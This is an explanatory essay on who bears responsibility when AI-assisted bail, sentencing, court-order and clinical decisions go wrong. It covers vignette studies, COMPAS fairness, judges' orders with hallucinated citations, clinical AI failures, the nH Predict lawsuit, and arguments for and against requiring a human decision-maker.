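# Responsibility for AI-assisted decisions in courts and clinical care: how moral stakes affect public judgement

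## What is being delegated, and what does it mean to hold someone responsible for it?

Courts and hospitals increasingly make decisions about people with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), software trained on past cases to search documents, estimate risks, analyse images or draft text. These decisions can determine whether a person goes to jail or whether a doctor finds a cancer in time. When such a decision turns out to be wrong, a judge or clinician, an employer and a software company may all have contributed to it, and people disagree about which of them should be held responsible. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this for well over a decade. More recently, psychologists have described such cases to members of the public and asked whom they hold responsible. A central question in that research is whether people assign more blame, or blame someone else, when a person's liberty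 or life is at stake.

In a bail decision, for example, a judge determines whether a person under arrest goes home until trial or waits in jail. When reading a scan such as a mammogram, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in medical images) determines whether it shows signs of breast cancer.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing part or all of a decision to an AI system. The statement that a system "decides" is shorthand for its output taking effect unless a person steps in.

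| Degree | Bail decision | Reading of a scan |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds material | Software collects the defendant's earlier charges and missed court dates | Software retrieves earlier images for comparison |
| AI recommends | Software produces a risk score or the advice "grant bail"; the judge weighs it with everything else | Software flags a suspicious area; the radiologist reads the whole image and decides |
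| AI decides and a human confirms | Software drafts the order; the judge looks for obvious mistakes and signs | Software writes the report; the radiologist signs it |
| AI decides alone | The order takes effect and no official has looked at the case | The report goes out and no doctor has looked at the image |

Official classifications divide the same range differently. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that American doctors use to describe their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classes software as "assistive" if it only supplies data for a doctor to interpret, "augmentative" if it derives a score or category without drawing a conclusion, and "autonomous" if it interprets the case by itself. Even "autonomous" software, at the lowest of its three levels, only makes a recommendation, which a doctor must accept or reject. At the middle level, the software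 acts, but a doctor has a chance to stop it first. At the highest, it starts treatment measures that continue until a doctor intervenes.

For courts, the important distinction is between finding material and making recommendations. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. A tool that searches case law by keyword counts as a search engine. A tool is "high-risk", which carries extra legal duties, if it drafts the judgment or if it analyses the facts of a case and suggests how precedents apply to them. *Recital 61* of the Act allows AI to support a judge but reserves the final decision for a human.

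Real arrangements don't fit neatly into the rows of the table. In the workflow that the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026) has presented, a court employee called a pretrial specialist uses standing orders from the state's Supreme Court and a statistical risk assessment to release defendants who qualify, without informing a judge. According to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page, the protocol covers people of low to moderate risk whose charges are nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours or certain lesser felonies; everyone else goes before a judge. The Berlin company Vara has gone further, with software that handles some mammograms without any person. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the software now has European certification to report clearly normal images with no radiologist involved, while at least one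 radiologist still reads all the others. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, published by The Next Web, reports that European screening programmes normally read every mammogram twice, and that Vara puts the share that turn out normal at around 97%.

Both schemes delegate only the decision that the person concerned would want. Kentucky's protocol can release a defendant without a judge, and Vara's software can report a woman's result as normal on its own, but jailing a defendant or diagnosing cancer still requires a person. This limits the harm from errors but does not remove it, because the software can still miss a tumour and report a normal result.

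How much the software does is also separate from how much control the human keeps. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) recounts two older ideas. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split automation into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and designers can automate each to a different degree. Shneiderman argued that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. Human oversight means that a person can inspect, correct or reject what the AI produces. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a human "in the loop" as one who approves each decision, "on the loop" as one who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and "over the loop" as one who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Oversight from over the loop takes little human effort at scale, but it detects individual harm late,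 so a week of faulty mammogram reports would show up in the statistics only after the patients had gone home.

### The three parts of moral stakes

The *moral stakes* of a decision are how severely it could harm a person, which of their rights or basic interests are at issue, and what duty the decider owes them. Practical guidance often combines these into one scale. *HAIF* (2026), a scheme for dividing work between people and AI, grades tasks by "consequence of error", and its top grade covers legal, financial, safety and reputational damage. That may be enough for a manager deciding how closely to check a piece of work, but it does not distinguish an expensive lawsuit from a wrongful night in a cell.

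The parts can vary independently. For example, when a judge wrongly refuses bail, the harm is more severe if the defendant is held for six months instead of one night, because they could lose a job and a home. The right to liberty and the judge's duty are the same in both cases.

A defendant spends an unnecessary night in jail because a risk score was too high, and a patient spends an unnecessary night on a ward because software flagged a harmless shadow on a lung scan. The harm is roughly equal, but the patient agreed to stay and could have left, while the state holds the defendant by force. It does so even though defendants are innocent until proven guilty and entitled to reasonable bail, a premise on which the Kentucky Court of Justice bases its programme.

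People can also have different duties when the stakes are the same. A treating radiologist and a researcher who studies anonymous images might miss the same tumour in a woman's mammogram. Her life is in equal danger either way, but only the radiologist had taken on her care.

Bail decisions can also go wrong in two ways. A wrongful refusal takes away the defendant's liberty. A wrongful release may lead to an assault on a stranger, which could well be the worse harm, although the judge has no personal relation to the stranger comparable to the one with the defendant. Describing an experiment as "high stakes" is therefore ambiguous, because the phrase can refer to the severity of the harm or the right involved. Researchers can test severity by changing the harm from a broken finger to a death. But if they compare a parking fine with a prison sentence, they change both the severity and the right,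 and cannot tell which affected people's answers.

### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose software labels a mammogram normal, a radiologist glances at the image and agrees, and a year later it turns out that the tumour was visible all along. "The radiologist was responsible" could mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of responsibility, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) uses eight. Five senses cover most of what people argue about.

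*Causal responsibility* is the least demanding kind. Porter and colleagues adopt a test under which an actor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Many actors can pass this test at once, including the software that gave the wrong label, the radiologist who glanced quickly at the image, and perhaps the hospital that halved the time for each image.

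*Blame* is a negative moral judgement of an actor for a harm. According to Porter and colleagues, an actor deserves blame only if the actor caused the harm, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a standard of care or respect for others. AI can make the conditions of control and foresight harder to meet. When no human seems to meet those two conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

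*Liability* is a legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying compensation. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the most common basis for liability is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. A person or company can also be liable without being personally at fault. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed, and under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect even if it took care.

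*Answerability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects, whether or not anything went wrong. Lima and colleagues test for it with the sentence "The (agent) should justify their advice."

*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) describes *forward-looking responsibility* as the expectation that an agent will fulfil a duty to bring something about in the future, whereas backward-looking responsibility concerns what an agent has already produced. In the mammogram case, forward-looking responsibility includes preventing the next miss and repairing the harm this one caused, for instance by recalling other women whose scans the same software cleared.

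An actor can have one kind of responsibility without another. The software helped to cause the missed diagnosis, but in Porter and colleagues' view it can bear neither blame nor liability, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person. The hospital may have to pay for its radiologist's negligence even if its managers did nothing wrong. A head of radiology who took up the post last month had no part in the error but is still responsible for preventing another. A judge who refuses bail on good evidence owes the defendant reasons but deserves no blame. A judge who signs a refusal without reading it is blameworthy, but many legal systems shield judges from claims for damages over their rulings.

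These distinctions get lost in practice. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, finds that legal liability, the clinician's duties, the hospital's governance and the vendor's obligations are "frequently conflated". A survey that asks only who is "responsible" can cause the same confusion, because two people can give the same answer and mean different things.

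### Who can bear it

Responsibility for an AI-assisted decision could fall on the human reviewer (the judge, clinician or official who checks or confirms the output), the institution that deployed the system, the developer that built it, or the AI system itself. People seldom pick just one. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 77.4% of respondents held the clinician responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the healthcare institution. These figures total well over 100%, so many respondents must have named more than one. Some clinicians are stricter with themselves. "It's always on the radiologist, not on the AI," one participant said in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care.

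Most philosophers and lawyers rule out holding an AI system responsible, but members of the public often do not. Lima and colleagues found that their participants blamed AI and human agents to a similar degree for the same bail task. These ratings are evidence of how people judge, but they do not make the software a proper target of blame.

### How a vignette experiment works

A survey like the Romanian one records opinions but cannot show what would change them. To study that, researchers mostly use vignette experiments. They write several versions of a short case that differ in some chosen respect, assign participants to the versions at random, and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the difference in the text.

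*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) reports an experiment with 300 adults aged 18 to 35, none of them legal experts. Each participant read one version of a legal decision that had turned out badly because mitigating information received too little weight. In the low-AI version, the software only searched and organised documents. In the moderate version, it produced a recommendation that the human reviewer could inspect, revise or reject. In the high-AI version, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming. Participants rated the reviewer's responsibility from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.56 for the low-AI version, 4.44 for the moderate version and 3.87 for the high-AI version.

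Is a drop of 1.69 points large? That depends on how much people differ from one another anyway, which is what *Cohen's d*, a standardised effect size, takes into account. It divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of answers within the groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD, where for groups of equal size SD = √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 2)

The spreads (standard deviations) in the low-AI and high-AI groups were 0.84 and 0.91, which combine to about 0.88, so d is 1.69 / 0.88, or roughly 1.9. It is about 1.3 between the low and moderate versions and about 0.6 between the moderate and high versions. By Jacob Cohen's rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 1.9 means that the average participant in the low-AI group gave a higher rating than about 97% of the high-AI group, compared with 58% for a d of 0.2. Because d has no units,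 it can be used to compare studies that used different scales. The comparison is imperfect because a more uniform sample has a smaller spread and so yields a larger d for the same gap.

Liu and Li changed the software's function, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the three, so it is unclear which caused the large effect size. Their scale also averages items on legal responsibility, accountability, blame and the duty to prevent error, so the score doesn't show which of these changed. The AI system's rating, on a separate scale, rose from 1.99 to 4.76 across the versions, more than the reviewer's fell, so the ratings are not shares of a fixed total.

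Realistic vignettes have drawbacks too. Lima and colleagues based theirs on the records of real defendants in Florida and their scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. They turned scores of 1 to 5 into "grant bail" and 6 to 10 into "deny bail". Defendants who scored 5 and 6 therefore had opposite recommendations, and participants evaluated advice that was more clear-cut than the score a judge would see.

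The gap between vignette studies and real complaints and verdicts is even wider. A participant reads a paragraph stating that an error occurred, and can rate everyone involved harshly without consequence. An injured patient may not know that software was involved, needs money and courage to complain, and often has a lawyer advising which defendant is worth suing. Jurors listen to rival experts for days, receive instructions on what negligence requires, and must deliberate to reach a joint verdict. A vignette study can show that a feature of a case shifts lay judgement, and in which direction, but it can't show how many more patients would sue or how a jury would decide.

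## Where do courts and clinics use AI, and what has gone wrong?

At the end of 2026, AI in courts and hospitals mostly finds material, drafts text or offers recommendations, and a person makes the decision, but errors still get through. In the court failures with the fullest public record, the software had only helped with research or drafting, and false material ended up in court orders because nobody checked it.

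### Risk scores for bail and sentencing

COMPAS, whose scores Lima and colleagues used in their vignettes, is the most disputed risk-scoring tool in American courts. An official uses the defendant's record and an interview to fill in a 137-item questionnaire on matters such as age, earlier arrests, drug use and work. The questionnaire has no question about race. The software combines some of the answers into a weighted sum, then converts that sum to a score from 1 to 10 by ranking it against a reference group. A score of 8 for general reoffending means that the defendant's sum is higher than that of at least 70% of the group, not that the defendant has an 80% chance of reoffending.

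*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

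Both sides were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how they fit together. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged defendants who reoffend, and TPR the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags, is then

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

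In the Broward data, about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. If a tool had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and a true positive rate (TPR) of 60% in both groups, its false positive rate would still be about 42% for Black defendants (0.51 / 0.49 × 0.4) and 26% for white defendants (0.39 / 0.61 × 0.4). As long as the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, no imperfect tool can have the same PPV, TPR and false positive rate for both.

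The dispute is therefore over which kind of equality matters more. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended wants to be no more likely than anyone else to be wrongly flagged as high risk. In addition, p is based on recorded charges, so heavier policing of one group can raise that group's figure even if its behaviour is no different.

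The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use of COMPAS scores at sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis, who had received a six-year prison term, argued that he could not challenge a formula that its developer kept secret. The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider the scores as long as the scores do not determine the sentence, and it required a written warning about their limits. On that reasoning, the sentence remains the judge's own decision even if the score strongly influences it.

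### Small claims

Reports of AI replacing judges have been greatly exaggerated. In 2019 Wired reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for contract disputes worth less than €7,000. Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied in 2022 having any such project, and said it was looking at automating procedural steps, such as those for payment orders. In Germany, the local court in Frankfurt tested a program called Frauke on air passengers' compensation claims, which arrive in large numbers and differ mainly in the flight details. Frauke extracts those details from the filings and suggests passages from earlier rulings. The judge chooses among the passages and decides the case.

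*U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) describes an AI chatbot in Florida's courts that guides people without a lawyer through court filings in several languages. Although the chatbot does not decide claims, a person who follows bad advice from it could lose one.

### Research and drafting by judges

Figures on how many judges use AI are weak. A UNESCO survey published in 2024 covered 563 "judicial operators" in 96 countries, including judges, prosecutors and lawyers. It found that 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. The respondents were not a random sample, and the survey's 44% figure combines judges with other professions.

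According to Saxena, the law professor Harry Surden said at a Stanford conference in April 2026 that over 60% of US federal judges had used AI at least once in their work. Saxena names no survey behind the figure, which includes judges who tried AI once as well as those who use it daily. At the same event Yvonne Campos, a judge in San Diego County, described a survey of 135 judges there. Between 10% and 12% replied, or about 14 to 16 people. Most of the judges were unwilling to discuss the subject, and several who had tried AI gave up after it produced inaccurate information. Heavy caseloads put pressure on judges to try AI, and panellists spoke of judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings.

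The typical error of these tools is the *hallucination*, a fluently worded but invented fact, quotation or source. According to Surden, there have been at least 1,000 recorded incidents of lawyers giving federal courts invented citations. The opposing side and the judge can catch a lawyer's invented citation before it has any effect, but a judge's order that contains one takes effect at once.

### The Mississippi order

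*Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* is a challenge to House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes and the discussion of certain "divisive concepts" in public schools. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal district judge, issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law until the court can hear both sides. The order misquoted the statute and named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, later pointed out in a letter to the judge that the order also referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case.

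The state's lawyers asked for a correction within two days. Wingate replaced the order on 23 July and removed the first version from the public docket. *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, noted that the replacement still cited "Cousins v. School Bd. of City of Norfolk", a supposed 1974 appeals court ruling that does not appear to exist. In August Wingate described the errors as "clerical" and issued a preliminary injunction (a longer-lasting block on the law) that incorporated the replacement order by reference.

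Wingate explained what had happened only after Grassley wrote to him. In a letter of 21 October 2025 to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and drafting tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket". His chambers then posted the early draft without the usual rounds of review and citation checking. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and said that he had taken action over the clerk's conduct. Under his new procedure, a second clerk would review every draft, and a printed copy of each cited case would be attached. He also accepted that he was responsible for checking the cases in his orders.

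The letter's failure to mention the Cousins citation is a serious weakness. If the only problem had been that the wrong draft went out, the replacement should have been free of errors.

Vance and Bose (2026), in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*, reported after the hearing that the state had asked the appeals court for a new judge, partly because of the AI-assisted order. On 22 October 2026 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit agreed, vacated the injunction and sent the case back to a different judge. In the opinion, long passages of which National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reprints, the panel put the responsibility on Wingate, writing that he had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". In one sarcastic aside, it named AI as a possible culprit, writing that the district court, "or perhaps,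 being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law.

The panel reassigned the case more because of what Judge Wingate did after the invented facts were discovered than because of the clerk's use of Perplexity. Wingate had cut those facts without explaining why the order should still stand. The panel thought that, after such an embarrassment, he might be tempted to prove his first view right. It added that returning the case to him would lower public esteem for the courts, and that a fresh start was worth the repeated work.

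The panel also held that Wingate had misread both the statute and the precedents, so the invented material was not the only ground for its decision. Wingate's letter confirms that AI helped to produce the first order, but neither the letter nor the panel's aside establishes that AI wrote the legal reasoning in the injunction. One panel member, Judge Haynes, joined only the opinion's final paragraph, according to the text in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026). That paragraph refers to "extraordinarily grave errors" and orders the reassignment, but it leaves out the harsher remarks about Wingate's motives.

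The teachers and students with the most to lose had no part in the drafting. They had won protection from Mississippi's DEI ban but lost it on appeal, subject to a possible rehearing. Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that the blocked parts of the law would take effect seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing passed, or after the court refused a request.

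### Oklahoma, Georgia and the question of who checks

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's December newsletter, says that an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator from the Oklahoma State Bureau of Investigation that he had used ChatGPT for research. An order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist. By this account, he did the research and drafting himself rather than through a clerk or lawyer. Dechert describes the matter as a misconduct investigation and reports no finding against him so far, only his own admission.

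According to The Washington Times (2025), the office of a second federal judge, Judge Neals, first told a reporter that a "temporary assistant" had used AI. Neals later wrote to Grassley that a law student had used ChatGPT for legal research.

In the Georgia case, Hannah Payne was convicted of murder for shooting a driver after a hit-and-run and is serving a life sentence with the possibility of parole. A trial court denied her a new trial in September 2025. American judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, and the false citations in this one apparently came from the prosecutor's draft, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026). When the appeal reached the Georgia Supreme Court in March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson told the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, that the order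 contained at least five citations to nonexistent cases. At least five more citations did not support the point they were cited for. Leslie answered that somebody had revised the order she prepared, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist* (2026).

Her superior, District Attorney Tasha Mosley, contradicted her. In WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta prosecutor apologizes to court*, Mosley says that there had been no such revision, that AI had probably written the draft, and that office policy forbade it. The office withdrew nine citations, accepted "full responsibility" on behalf of the State and said it would discipline Leslie. Mosley's statement that AI probably wrote the draft is her belief about a document from her own office, not a finding.

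The trial judge had signed the order, but the apology and the discipline concerned only the prosecutor. A California appeals court treated the same omission more strictly. Campos told the Stanford conference that in March 2026 the court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied. Saxena reports Campos's conclusion that judges who sign AI-generated work unchecked can now expect discipline.

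Courts have shown little sympathy for lawyers who plead ignorance of the technology. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in New Mexico, filed a brief in a murder appeal that included police testimony and witnesses ChatGPT had made up. He said he had not understood how far AI could invent facts, and called it an honest mistake. The state's Supreme Court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*. His client, who was appealing a life sentence, got a new lawyer.

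### AI in clinical care

Hospitals use AI more widely than courts do, much of it for paperwork. The US health department's office for health information technology found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey of 1,183 doctors, 66% used some form of AI, up from 38% in 2023. About 21% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 12% for help with diagnosis. Use is probably higher in 2026, given the rise between 2023 and 2024. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, though authorisation doesn't show that any hospital uses a device.

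Image-reading software can flag suspicious areas and can also triage images, determining how much human attention each one gets. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The trial's first report, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), covered about 80,000 women. Reading work was 44% lower in the AI group than with standard double reading, and at least as many cancers were detected. But good results in one place may not carry over to another. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites radiology systems whose performance dropped substantially at hospitals whose patients differed from those in the training data.

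Software that predicts a patient's risk has produced clearer failures. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, on some 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Clinicians who receive so many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones, and if a patient then dies, the record will contain an alert that a nurse or doctor dismissed.

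A different fault affected an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm used patients' predicted costs as a measure of how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same illnesses, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. They made up 17.7% of the patients it selected automatically, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias. The developers chose cost as the target, the health systems bought the product, and no clinician made an error at the bedside.

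AI that drafts medical notes carries a less obvious risk. It can invent a sentence that misleads the next doctor who reads the record. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi, Mei and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model that some medical note-taking products use. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. The recordings were not medical consultations, so the rate in a clinic could be higher or lower.

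Nobody has a reliable count of the patients AI systems have injured. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, which found only 22 eligible studies among 1,065 records, identifies weak monitoring after a device reaches the market as one of four main gaps in American regulation. In Britain the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, has warned that doctors and the health service could be liable for AI errors under malpractice rules. In *UK Doctors and NHS Face Legal Risks Over AI Errors in Healthcare*, the OECD's incident monitor classes that warning as a hazard because it involved no specific injury. This lack of cases is poor evidence of safety, because a tumour that software missed may look in the records like any other missed tumour. Errors in court orders are easier to find, since the orders are public and opposing lawyers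 have every reason to read them closely.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

Insurers' use of AI can determine whether a patient receives care that a doctor has recommended. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used a program called nH Predict for older patients who leave hospital and need a nursing home or rehabilitation. The program estimates how long a patient will need that care by comparing them with earlier patients in a database.

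In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One patient was Gene Lokken, aged 91, who had broken his leg and ankle. The complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* alleges that the company used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment, and that his family then paid for his care until he died. It also alleges that managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who did not. If so, the people involved had little power to correct the estimate. UnitedHealth denies this and says that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It says the tool only helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that its coverage decisions follow the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

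The complaint's best-known figure is a 90% error rate, which the plaintiffs derive from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which would be two appeals for every 1,000 denials, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 90% figure may show that the appeals were usually justified, but it doesn't establish the error rate for the 998 denials that weren't appealed.

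In February 2025, District Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the coverage decisions. He made no finding about how the company had used nH Predict, including whether the people at naviHealth reviewed the program's estimates or merely passed them on. The plaintiffs accuse the insurer, and neither the treating doctors nor the software is a defendant.

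## Should a human make the decision when liberty or life is at stake?

The families suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict's estimates were wrong and, separately, that the program replaced doctors' judgement. If every estimate had been right, would a patient still have had reason to want a doctor to decide?

### The argument from moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, an AI decision can be unjust even if human experts would have decided the same way. Her argument has three premises:

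1. Everyone has a claim to *recognition respect*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents. Nobody has to earn it.
2. If a decision puts a person's life or liberty at stake, and the decider already has a duty to that person, respect requires a moral agent to "bear the moral weight". The agent must endorse the decision as their own, knowing what it will do to this person's life.
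3. An AI system cannot do this.

A court or hospital that leaves a decision about someone's liberty or life to an AI system therefore fails to respect that person, however accurate the system is.

A judge who reads out a sentence calculated by software, without deciding for herself that it is right for this defendant, only reports a result. The third premise rests largely on what Susienka calls shared vulnerability. A judge can understand what a sentence means to the defendant and feel compassion because she could herself fall ill, lose a child or go to prison, whereas software has no body or emotions and nothing to lose.

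Susienka singles out judges and doctors because they have duties to a particular person whether or not they use software. A judge owes the defendant justice and respect, and a doctor owes the patient care. Judges and doctors also usually have time to think, unlike a soldier or driver who must take over from a machine in seconds. Her argument therefore depends on the duty of the person deciding as well as on the severity of the harm.

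She adds that delegating these decisions also harms the people who would otherwise make them. Judges who must impose a harsh sentence on someone in front of them have a reason to ask whether the law is right, and a society that automates sentencing may lose the habit of questioning its laws.

The second premise is the most doubtful. Susienka supports it partly by claiming that AI judges people by group statistics, such as those for their postcode, and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. The claim about probability is too strong. A doctor who estimates a patient's chance of surviving an operation relies on what happened to earlier patients, and would be negligent to ignore it. The patient can fairly demand that the doctor also consider how she differs from those patients, but software can take some of those differences into account too.

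People can also fail to bear the weight of a decision. A judge with more than 100 cases in a morning has little time to think about how each order will affect the defendant's life. Under Susienka's premise, both this hearing and an automated one would be wrong, so a right to a human decision would not be enough.

Juries are a better example of what she has in mind. Chakravarti, who studies them, argues that jurors must work out whether their doubt calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is too weak, and that this struggle is part of taking responsibility for a punishment. She also cites the legal scholar James Whitman's view that a unanimous verdict lets twelve people share the moral burden. Susienka objects to spreading responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it, but jurors seem able to share it and still feel it because, unlike the committee that bought a court's software,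 each of them has seen the defendant and voted to convict.

Scholars disagree about whether defendants should be able to give up the right to a human decision. Susienka would let people choose an AI judge, for example if human judges have a record of bias against people like them. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) opposes this because nobody should induce vulnerable people to trade away basic rights, even if they would be better off in utilitarian terms. The worry is realistic, since a defendant in jail who can have an AI hearing tomorrow or a human judge in three weeks is hardly making a free choice.

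### The cost of insisting on a human

If software makes fewer errors than judges do, requiring judges to decide causes harm that the software would have prevented. The people harmed have the same interest in life and liberty that Susienka wants to protect.

A hypothetical court has 1,000 bail cases. If released, 200 of the defendants would commit a crime before trial and 800 would not. Judges detain 25% of the 800 and release 40% of the 200. The software detains 20% of the 800 and releases 30% of the 200. In the last two rows of the table, a judge reviews every output, corrects 30% of the software's errors, and overturns either 5% or 10% of its correct decisions.

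| Who decides | Needless detentions | Harmful releases | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| Software alone | 160 | 60 | 220 |
| Software, with a judge who overturns 5% of its correct decisions | 144 | 49 | 193 |
| Software, with a judge who overturns 10% of its correct decisions | 176 | 56 | 232 |

If a needless detention lasts 30 days, using judges alone instead of software alone adds 1,200 days in jail for people who would have committed no crime. It also releases 20 more people who go on to commit a crime. Similarly, if 60 women in a screening programme have cancer, and radiologists miss 20% of cancers while software misses 15%, using radiologists instead of software leaves three more women undiagnosed.

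The last two rows show that review can help or hurt. It reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > o × (1 − e)

where e is the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. In the example e is 22% and c is 30%, so review does more good than harm as long as the judge overturns fewer than about 8.5% of the correct decisions. If the software's error rate were only 5%, that limit would drop to 1.6%. The better the software, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it.

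Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, warns that a human backstop could raise the overall error rate. He also thinks that software often makes fewer errors than people at tasks both can perform. He cites an estimate that courts could cut repeat offending among released domestic violence defendants from 20% to 10% by following a forecast instead of judges' decisions. He also gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which gave in to pressure from residents and dropped an effective program for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to having people choose, and they found far fewer.

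The bail figures call for more caution than the pipe figures because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, whereas a city can dig up a pipe and see whether it was defective. Researchers have to estimate the defendant's behavior from similar defendants whom judges released, and the judges may have seen something in the courtroom that isn't in the data.

People can also disagree about what counts as an error. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects to treating a bail decision as only a prediction about absconding or reoffending. A judge may also consider how serious the charge is and how detention would affect the defendant's children. Two judges could weigh these differently and both decide reasonably, in which case some of the apparent inconsistency between them is harmless.

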